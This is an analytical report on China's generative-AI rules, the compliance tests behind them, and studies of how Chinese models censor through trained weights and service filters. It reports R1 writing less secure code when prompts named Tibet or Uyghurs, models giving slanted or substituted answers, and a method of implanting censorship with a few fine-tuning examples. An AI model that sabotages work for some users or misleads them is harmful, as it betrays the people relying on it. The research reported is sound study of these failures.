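Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The phrase is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot, though the April 2023 draft went further and required an assessment of every service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The Measures do not apply to companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public.

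For penalties, Article 21 mostly refers regulators to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The draft also included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. Dropping them was a small concession, because regulators can still impose fines under other laws, as Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures* notes, and a suspension would cost a large company far more than 100,000 yuan.

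The more important changes relaxed the draft's requirement that all training data and output be true, accurate and objective, which *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes as effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars published proposals to soften it, and Baidu, which had just released its own chatbot, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve the data. Singer and Sheehan attribute the changes to a weak economy and to the shock of ChatGPT, which had shown Chinese leaders that their companies were behind.

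### Turning prohibitions into numbers

The pass marks are in a national standard rather than in the Measures. The standard is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it in May 2026. Much of it comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which are among the companies that take the test, helped to draft the 2025 standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

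An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values. These repeat the prohibitions in Article 4 almost word for word, with a final entry for anything else the law forbids. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

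The first numerical limit applies to training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a web domain or an open dataset, the company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means any of the first 29 risks, the company may not use the source. The company repeats the check after collection.

Suppose a company samples 1,000 pages from each of two websites. If 20 pages of a general encyclopedia, or 2%, contain forbidden content, the company may collect the site and filter out those pages. If 300 pages of a human rights group's site, or 30%, contain forbidden content, the company must leave out the whole site, including the pages that broke no rule. An assessor later checks the filtered data. At least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items must pass manual inspection, and at least 98% of a much larger sample must pass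 a software check.

A company that uses foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, a term the standard does not define. Chinese engineers told the Financial Times that training data was the harder part of compliance because most models learn mainly from English text, as Davies (2024) reports in *Communist AI?*. The 2024 document also banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, but the 2025 standard does not include this ban.

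The company then builds its own test materials:

- **Keyword library:** at least 10,000 sensitive terms, with weekly updates. Each of the eight political risks needs at least 200 terms and each of the nine discrimination risks at least 100. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the company decides what most of the list covers.
- **Content questions:** at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with monthly updates.
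- **Questions to refuse:** at least 500, covering the political and discrimination risks.
- **Questions to answer:** at least 500, with at least 20 on each of thirteen subjects. Nine concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

At least 90% of the model's answers to the content questions must be free of all 31 risks. The rule covers the model's output before any other software changes it, so a company cannot pass by adding a keyword filter to a model that keeps producing forbidden content.

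### Two models take the test

One hypothetical model refuses every political question, along with the usual harmful requests. Another refuses nothing and answers in line with its training data. The sample sizes and pass marks in the table come from the standard's appendix on assessment.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Refuses all politics | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of listed risks | Passes | Probably fails |
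| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | Passes | Fails with 0% |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | Fails with about 16% | Passes with 0% |

The first model passes the content test because a refusal contains nothing forbidden, but it fails the test on questions it should answer. If it refuses to discuss China's political system, image, history and martyrs, and each subject has the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 500, it refuses 80 of the 500. A sample of 300 would then include about 48 refusals, more than three times the 15 allowed.

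The second model fails on the questions it should refuse because it answers them, however good its answers are. It will probably fail the content test too. Questions on the eight political risks must make up at least 400 of a bank of 2,000, or about 200 in a sample of 1,000. If the model writes something forbidden in more than half of those 200 answers, it scores below 90%, even if every other answer is acceptable.

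To pass all three tests, a model must refuse obvious provocations and answer other questions about China without saying anything forbidden. Suppose a user asks how the country's political system works. A refusal counts towards the 5% limit. A critical answer may count as harming the nation's image and lower the content score. A dry factual answer could pass, since the standard does not require praise, but the company cannot be sure how an assessor will judge a sentence about, say, the lack of competitive elections. Answering in the government's own terms is safest because it avoids these risks, and state media supplies plenty of such wording as training data.

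Unlike a social network, a chatbot developer can therefore fail by being too cautious.

Companies can weaken the limit on refusals because they write the questions. If the refusing model's developer expanded the bank to 2,000 questions but kept only 20 on each of the four forbidden subjects, the model would refuse 4% of the bank and usually pass. Such a bank would hardly be "representative", as the standard requires, but the standard sets no maximum size. The limit also does not cover every political request. A company could classify requests for help with petitions and critical opinion pieces, like those Liu and colleagues sent to Chinese models, as questions to refuse, or leave them out of both banks.

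### Ordinary safety and a "recommended" standard

Much of the standard would be unremarkable in other countries. Companies must get people's consent before training on their personal information, and must let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. If the opt-out is in a menu, it must take no more than four clicks. Services for children must have limits that parents can set. Developers must check their models for backdoors, keep training systems separate from those that serve the public, and provide a way to complain. The discrimination risks in the standard include discrimination based on sex, age, religion and health.

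The standard has less on the catastrophic risks that concern many AI safety researchers. A paragraph in the 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard leaves this paragraph out.

In *Guided Intelligence*, a report for the China Media Project, Colville, Yang and colleagues examined sample test questions that appear to come from the standards committee. They found only one about biological weapons, and it asked how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them. None tested whether a model would help someone commit suicide. A question about using the internet to promote democratisation in Taiwan was listed as a threat to national unity, and one about when human rights could be justified as a tool to destabilise a country was listed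 under subversion. The samples suggest that the categories are still vague, even though the pass marks are precise.

The standard is formally voluntary. The T in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended", and mandatory national standards have the prefix GB alone. The 2025 version is also softer in form than the 2024 one, which had the pass marks for refusals in the main text and a binding list of risks. Both are now in appendices marked "for reference", though the main text still requires 90% clean output and refers to the list. Companies were previously told to suspend users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, but can now set the number themselves.

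In practice, a company that wants to launch a public chatbot has little choice but to follow the standard. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing and testing, and without a filing the service is illegal. Under the 2024 rules, a company assessed its model itself or hired someone to do so, and attached the report to its application. If it did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report, which gave the managers a personal reason to be careful. A company could admit that it had missed a requirement if it explained why and said how it would comply later, so the regulator had room to approve an imperfect model.

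### What the regulator tests

The regulator also tests models itself. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part in a review, in which officials asked each model large batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the article at length. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special team came to the office and audited the model in a conference room. The model failed the first time. The reason "wasn't very clear" to the company, which had to ask its competitors what to do. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The model passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

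The regulator's tests also limit refusals, according to consultants who help companies through the process. The newspaper described the limit as 5% of the questions put to a model. In the written standard, the limit covers only questions the model should answer, and the model must refuse almost all the questions in a separate bank of those it should refuse.

Companies prepare far more questions than the published minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the CAC required between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These figures are at least ten times those in the standard. Like the account from Hangzhou, they come from anonymous sources, but both suggest that companies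 have to satisfy more than the public document requires. Colville and colleagues add that the CAC's exact criteria are unknown and that companies do not publish their keyword lists or assessments.

Some evidence suggests that models in 2024 did poorly on political questions. A laboratory at Fudan University, which helped draft both versions of the standard, asked chatbots hard questions about socialist values. ByteDance's model scored highest, at only 66.4%, according to Lider's *China creates socialist artificial intelligence* (2024). This is well below the 90% pass mark, but the laboratory chose difficult questions, which made its test harder than one in which a company samples its own questions.

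Approvals have nevertheless accelerated. Singer and Sheehan count 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and take the increase as a sign that the authorities are more confident that they can control what models produce. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator approved 133 services in September and October, or about 66 a month, compared with about 20 in 2024.

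Another 955 applications had completed a registration with local offices, which is simpler than a filing because the applications run on a model that already has one. The political answers trained into one approved model can therefore appear in many products whose makers never tested those answers themselves. Each application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The notice counts only successful filings, so it does not show how many companies failed, gave up or waited months for approval.

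### Campaigns and rules for AI companions

Supervision continues after approval. In April 2025, the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included services that had skipped the filing process and companies with weak control over their training data. Another campaign followed in 2026. By early September, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to the regulator's own figures, reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

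The 2026 campaign was mainly about what people do with AI. Its declared targets were fabricated news, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and harm to minors. Xinhua's examples include accounts that cloned the faces and voices of public figures, and chatbot characters with sexually explicit dialogue. None of these examples is openly political, although "false information" can be a political category in China. The campaign also affected the models themselves. The CAC reported tighter review of training data and output for Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao.

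China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement in 2026 to new rules for particular sectors and to the requirement, in force since September 2025, to label AI-generated content. The most relevant sector rules, on chatbots that imitate people, took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction, such as companionship, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction.

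A companion service may not aim to replace a user's social life, control the user psychologically or encourage addiction. Its output may not flatter users excessively or damage their real relationships. When a user seems too dependent, the company must display a reminder, such as a pop-up, that the user is talking to a machine. These rules cover how a model treats users as well as the opinions it expresses, and many people outside China share the concerns behind them.

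The rules are also hard to apply, since "excessive" flattery is as vague as harm to the national image. ByteDance and Alibaba did not wait to see how regulators would interpret them. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that both companies withdrew user-created chatbot characters before the rules took effect.

### The official case and doubts about enforcement

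The Chinese authorities present the rules as a way to develop AI safely. The Interim Measures list their purposes as healthy development, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens, and place "equal emphasis on development and security". The same pairing appears in the title of an article in Guangming Daily, a party newspaper for intellectuals. Cowhig (2026) translated it as *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar listed among the standard's drafters, wrote an analysis of the rules whose title translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

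The case for the rules is strongest on impersonation, privacy and child protection, where they address harms that most governments recognise. It does not justify treating damage to the nation's image as a safety risk. A government can protect children from sexual content without stopping adults from criticising their leaders, and the standard contains no argument for combining the two.

The claim that the rules allow development has proved more accurate than some critics expected. In July 2024, the Language Log post that quoted the Financial Times predicted that such testing would make China's AI efforts "end in abject failure". About six months later, DeepSeek released R1, which Singer and Sheehan place at the global frontier. They also think the technical standards, though burdensome, gave developers a clearer idea of how to comply. R1's success does not show that the rules did not hold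 developers back, since nobody knows what the same companies would have built without them.

The authorities may also be unable to enforce the rules in full. In the introduction to its translation, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given "cutthroat competition" and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. The standard requires a fresh internal assessment after every important update, but a company in a hurry could skip one by deciding that an update was unimportant. Regulators can inspect records and sample answers, but they cannot read everything that more than a thousand services produce.

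Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that repression weakens the tools of censorship, because people who fear punishment write fewer critical posts and use coded language. Software that learns from those posts then has too few examples of dissent to recognise it. Studies that simulated adding posts from foreign platforms found that this did not fill the gap.

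Law writes about social media, where censors have to recognise new slang from millions of users. New slang probably also causes trouble for the keyword lists and classifiers that check what chatbot users type. It should matter less for training the model's own answers, because a developer can write examples of forbidden and approved replies, or have another model write them.

The authorities may also not need perfect enforcement. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot's answer reaches one person, while a social media post can reach millions, so an occasional forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen does little to threaten the party's control. The pass mark for content seems to fit this view, since it allows up to 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 before any filtering.

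The rules also have effects outside mainland China. According to Colville and colleagues, most of the models that Chinese government bodies promote abroad are versions of models with a CAC filing, so foreign users may receive answers shaped by training to pass a Chinese test. China also wants a larger role in setting rules elsewhere. In November 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation, one of the two bodies that issued GB/T 45654-2025, announced that China had led the proposal for what it called the first international standard on governing generative AI, according to People's Daily's *世界初の生成AIガバナンス推進の国際標準 中国が先頭に立ち提案* (2026).

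## Values in the weights compared with filters on the output

China's 90% rule applies to a model's unfiltered output, so a company has to train political limits into the model itself. Trained models still give some forbidden answers, so hosted Chinese chatbots also have filters that check questions and answers. A user who gets no answer often can't tell whether the model or a filter withheld it. Outside China the difference is large, because anyone who downloads the model gets the limits in its weights but not the filters, which run on the company's servers.

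### One question in a hosted chatbot

For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent the same 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese services in March 2025, in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. They decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service, which let them read text that the server had sent but the page did not display.

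One of the questions was "Who is the leader of China?" The model behind Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, answered it correctly in English, but separate software removed the answer. Qwen has an input check that can reject a question before the model receives it, and this check let the question through. (Kimi, a chatbot from Moonshot AI, rejected the question at this point in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese.) The server sends the answer in small pieces as the model produces them, and the traffic from Qwen contained a full reply that named Xi Jinping. An output check also reads the reply. It classed this one as sensitive, and the page showed a content security warning instead.

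Sometimes users see an answer before a filter removes it. When DW asked DeepSeek in English about the camps in Xinjiang, it gave a 677-word answer that used terms such as "mass detention" and "forced assimilation". Two seconds later the answer disappeared and DeepSeek suggested another subject. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek described the camps as vocational training centres.

The input check is more consistent than the output check. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input in all five attempts. Ablove and colleagues found 349 cases in which a service removed its answer to a question at least once, but the service did so every time in only 29 of them. The input check receives the same words on each attempt, whereas the model writes a slightly different answer each time, and only some versions contain something that triggers the output check.

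DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu's chatbot could also stop after searching the web and before starting an answer. When a question had passed the input check, DeepSeek answered 88% of the time if it skipped the search and 22% of the time if it completed one. This may be because search results bring forbidden material into an answer, or because sensitive questions are more likely to prompt a search.

Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These figures count only blocks by filters, not refusals written by the model, so they do not show that Doubao is the most permissive of the five. Liu and colleagues later found that Doubao refused even to classify most requests about organising in China. DeepSeek's input block is especially hard to recognise because it appears without any warning and looks just like a refusal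 by the model. Ablove and colleagues had to examine the network traffic to tell the two apart.

### The same question without the service

If the user had run the same Qwen model on their own computer, they would have read the answer about Xi, because nothing outside the model could have removed it. In a similar test, Fortune (2025) used a laptop to run a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The small model gave information about Xi, which the online R1 had not, and answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Uyghurs. It would not discuss whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. Because the laptop and the website were running different models, this comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of training.

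In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the R1 model outside DeepSeek's app. They took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, collected questions about them from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write more. They discarded every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety refusals would not count as censorship. Of the remaining questions, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

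R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it skipped the reasoning. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". It openly refused the other 2.7%. The filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused this, so the behaviour must come from the weights.

The researchers chose the 10,030 questions because R1 censored them, so they can't be used to measure how often R1 censors. To measure that, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics. Its lowest rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign, which ended in famine. When the researchers translated the original questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, perhaps because DeepSeek focused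 less on those two languages in training.

R1 retained the underlying knowledge. It translated and summarised deleted Chinese articles without any sign of censorship. When the researchers started its reasoning with a few ordinary words, it answered 97.86% of the 10,030 questions. DeepSeek seems to have trained the model how to respond to direct questions on these subjects, which is a shallower change than keeping the facts out of pretraining.

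DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored far fewer of the same questions. It gave stock answers to 12.92% of them and refused 0.48%. DeepSeek built both models on the same base model, so most of the gap probably comes from post-training. The comparison exaggerates the gap, though, because any model would look less censored than R1 on a list of questions R1 had failed. The researchers also ran V3 on Microsoft's cloud service instead of their own machines.

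Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, locally on all 10,030 questions and counted 13 clear refusals. They found the same model much stricter on Alibaba's own website but do not say by how much. Nearly all of QwQ-32B's censorship is therefore in the service, whereas a large part of R1's is in the weights.

In early 2024, Yu, in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, compared models on Hugging Face, where developers share weights, with the versions on Chinese platforms. Asked in Chinese about the rule of law, the Hugging Face version of the Baichuan model replied that political interference can affect China's courts, while the Chinese web version replied that the courts are independent. The web version gave a fluent answer instead of an error, so a simple blocklist can't explain the difference. Baichuan may have used a system prompt or a differently trained model.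 DeepSeek's answers followed the party line both on Hugging Face and on the Chinese web.

### Errors from the server

An error message can be evidence of a filter outside the model, because a language model does not produce one. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, encountered such errors while testing how well models answer questions about excerpts from annual reports, such as what a company's total revenue was. Moonshot's service rejected 20 questions for Kimi K2.6 as "high risk" when Spörer sent them directly, but Kimi answered all 20 when he sent identical requests through another company that forwards traffic to Moonshot. The model was the same, so the rejections came from a filter on the direct route.

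The rejections also show how crude a filter can be. Eight concerned the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi. Two concerned the American fashion company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions that protests in Hong Kong had disrupted business. Six concerned Nintendo, and Spörer found nothing political in its report. Three DeepSeek models also rejected five questions about Moutai. In the final results, the eight Chinese models refused only 18 of 23,736 questions, and no other model refused any. But Spörer reached three of the eight only through intermediaries, so those three, which refused nothing, may refuse some questions on their makers' own services.

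Server errors also appeared in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), a benchmark that put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and English. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten in both languages. It answered some by calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China. For others, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?", the server rejected the request with HTTP error 400. Ko interprets these errors as the result of a filter that acts before the model. The traffic that Ablove and colleagues recorded supports that reading, because Qwen's website had used the same error code a year earlier for questions that failed its input check. However, Ko used a single intermediary for every model and can't rule out that it did some of the filtering.

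The benchmark is weaker as a measure of how biased each model is. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name). A reply that neutrally set out both governments' claims could fail. Ko also suspects that Chinese developers deliberately push Beijing's position harder in English, mainly because DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. That gap comes from four questions the model passed only in Chinese. If language made no difference, four mismatches would all favor the same language one time in eight.

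### What distilled models and derivatives inherit

Other developers can reuse an open-weight model mainly by distilling it, which means training a different model on its answers, or by training its weights further to make a derivative. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns of "censorship leakage", in which products built on DeepSeek inherit its limits without their users knowing.

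Distillation passed on very little of R1's censorship. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions. These figures suggest that the censorship mostly does not transfer to distilled models, although Ko cites the study as evidence that it does. A likely reason is that the examples contained few political questions, so the smaller models had few censored answers to copy.

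A developer can make the limits transfer by adding a few examples to the training data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The new model censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. It scored 81.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 84.6% without the additions, and its score on a science test rose slightly. With only ten stock answers, the censorship rate was 82%, or 98.5% when all ten used the same refusal sentence. The training also led the model to censor other Chinese political topics and to skip its reasoning more often on ordinary science questions.

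A model built on another model starts from its weights, so it should inherit more from it. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. They tested four of them, all based on Qwen, with 300 political questions from a Chinese practice set for the official test. They searched each answer for refusals ("I cannot answer") or reservations ("As an AI language model").

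| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| Nine Qwen models | 29.7% to 67.0% |
| Japanese derivatives A and B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| Four Llama models | 0% to 21.3% |

The companies had trained all four derivatives on more Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not determine why two lost the limits and two kept them. A company that adapts a Chinese model therefore can't assume that extra training in the company's own language will remove the model's politics.

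The percentages alone are ambiguous because some of the questions ask for help with deception, which many developers would want a model to refuse, and one of the Llama models refused or hedged more often than derivative C. The wording of the answers is more informative. When asked how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence, derivative D called the movement "illegal, violent and destructive" rather than simply declining to help spread falsehoods. On a question about Taiwan, derivative C said that China's constitution obliges Chinese citizens to protect national unity. Such an answer contains no phrase of refusal, so the phrase count probably understates how much of the official account these models kept.

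Ito and Takaguchi asked every question in Chinese and told the models to answer in Chinese. Japanese users would mostly write in Japanese, and R1's lower rates in Korean and Farsi suggest that they might see less of this. Still, some derivatives of Chinese models have entered a Japanese government programme as "domestic base models", and few users would expect a model with that label to give answers that reflect Chinese constitutional law.

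### Retraining R1 to answer

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove R1's limits by training it further, and released the result as R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues report that the company identified about 300 censored topics and built a set of 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity said the new model kept R1's reasoning ability.

In their independent test, R1 1776 answered all 10,030 questions without a refusal or a stock answer, which confirms that the censorship was gone. The accuracy of those answers is less certain. On 600 of the questions, the researchers compared R1 1776 with the original R1, whose reasoning they had started as described above. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989 and a co-author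 of the Charter 08 manifesto. GPT-4.1 rejected both claims.

These results do not give an error rate for either model, since the judges only chose the better of two answers. The judges were also language models, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method. The result is still plausible, because a model trained to answer every question on a subject may invent details to fill gaps in its knowledge.

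The groups that edited R1 instead of retraining it removed the weights most closely associated with censorship and, according to Lin, reported little loss of general ability. Both methods require the skill and computers to handle a model of nearly 700 billion parameters, and Naseh and colleagues consider retraining at that scale beyond an academic budget. But once one company has retrained the model and published the weights, anyone can download them.

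### A possible side effect on computer code

Trained-in limits may also affect work unrelated to politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects sensitive in China. CrowdStrike tested the full 671-billion-parameter model, according to Apostol's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers* (2025).

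VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that 27.2% of the code R1 wrote had security flaws when the prompt said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. In another test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community centre that stored passwords properly but never checked who was logging in, so anyone could access the whole system. The flaws disappeared when CrowdStrike made the same request for a neutral organisation and place. R1 also refused 45% of requests related to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, even though its reasoning contained a workable plan for the code.

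Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI-generated summary of early press reports, also treats the intent as speculative. CrowdStrike suggests that the effect is a form of emergent misalignment, in which training R1 to respond negatively to certain names also made it work worse for the people associated with them. This fits the spread that Naseh and colleagues saw from Taiwan to science questions, but CrowdStrike did not test the idea directly by retraining a model with and without the political examples.

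The study covers one model and trigger words that CrowdStrike chose because it expected them to cause problems. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes the company as cautioning that R1 will not write insecure code every time such a word appears, and that other models may have their own trigger words. If the effect is real, it is a side effect of training that filters do not share, because a filter can block a program or let it through but cannot make it slightly worse.

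### Choosing between the layers

| | Trained into the weights | Filter around the service |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few dozen examples for a small model, but a large computing bill for one the size of R1 | Cheap to set up, with a small cost for every message |
| Precision | Covers questions nobody listed, but spreads to other topics and perhaps to code | Blocks the same question reliably, but also rejects harmless text such as Nintendo's report |
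| Visibility | Reads like any other answer | Often shows as an error or as vanishing text |
| Speed of change | Needs new training, and old copies stay as they were | Can change within hours |
| Reach abroad | Travels with downloads and into some derivatives | Affects foreigners only while they use the company's service |
| Ease of removal | Takes retraining or a suitable prompt, and may cost some accuracy | Disappears when someone runs the weights elsewhere |

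Filters also affect people abroad who use the hosted service. Ablove and colleagues repeated their questions from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same pattern of input blocks in all three. The companies apparently had not set different rules for each country, although they could have.

For a sudden event, a filter is the only practical choice. If a protest begins in a city square this evening, a company can add the square's name to its blocklist tonight. Filters also catch answers that training fails to prevent, which matters when regulators may punish a company for a single widely shared answer.

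A company that wants foreign developers to adopt its model has a reason to train few political limits into it and rely on strict filters instead. It can then satisfy Chinese regulators on its own website and still offer the rest of the world a less restricted model. Alibaba's release of QwQ-32B fits this pattern, though Naseh and colleagues had no evidence about the company's motives. The 90% rule limits how far a company can take this approach with a model it also offers to the public in China, unless it trains a separate version for release.

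Training limits into a model works better than filtering its output for a government that wants to influence people who never visit a Chinese website. Training is still unreliable, since two of the four Japanese derivatives lost the limits and Perplexity removed them on purpose.

A filter can delete a forbidden answer or replace it with a prepared message, but it can't write a new defence of government policy, as R1's training enables that model to do. A government that wants a model to argue for its policies, rather than just withhold answers, therefore needs developers to train the model to do so.

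## Refusing to answer compared with slanting the answer

Researchers have counted models' refusals more often than their slanted answers because a program can easily find the apology in a refusal but cannot easily detect slant. Newer studies measure the two separately, and several experiments have tested how slanted answers affect readers.

### Four ways to avoid a fact

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of tanks in central Beijing in June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, and asks what it shows. A model that avoids the subject can respond in at least four ways.

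| Kind of answer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gives no substantive information | "I can't discuss this image." |
| Omission | Leaves out the facts that matter most | Tanks are driving down a wide street. |
| Substitution | Replaces the real subject with a harmless one | The picture shows a military parade. |
| State-aligned framing | Advances the government's official account | The army is lawfully restoring order. |

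The parade answer is real, and the other three examples are invented. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the answer, which came from Qwen2-VL, a small Alibaba model that accepts images. The answer also included the claim that the scene conveyed "a sense of grandeur and national pride".

The categories overlap. Substitution often supports an official account, as in the parade example, but the substituted answer can also be nonsense. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the late dissident and Nobel peace laureate, and it described a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A refusal can also contain framing. When Yang and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL a photograph of a protest banner on Beijing's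 Sitong Bridge, it declined to describe the picture, called the banner "illegal political propaganda" and urged people to report such material to the authorities.

Chatbots from different companies also handle the same question differently. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots about its press freedom index, which placed China third from last in 2025. DeepSeek apologised and claimed that its training did not cover the question. Alibaba's Qwen gave the previous year's ranking and added that the government guarantees freedom of expression. Baidu's Ernie called the organisation a "Western political instrument disguised as a defender of press freedom". The group sent more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found that DeepSeek refused most often, while the other two gave longer and sometimes misleading answers. It published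 no counts, so the test does not show how large the difference is.

### Which models refuse, and on what subjects

Pan and Xu published their measurements in PNAS Nexus in February 2026. They sent nine models 145 requests, most of which took the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, organisation or law. They drew the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They sent each request to each model in 100 separate conversations.

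In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models, all versions of GPT or Llama, refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning that they lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan refused most often but failed only about 8% of the time. In some failed answers, the model disputed the question's premise, as when one replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. One answer about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not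 mention the national firewall. A model can also get such facts wrong because it doesn't know them, and this measure can't distinguish that from censorship.

Answer length is weaker evidence. Chinese models wrote less on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. But their article's supplement shows that much of the gap came from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer and was just as wordy on harmless subjects. ChatGLM and DeepSeek wrote more than Llama 2 did.

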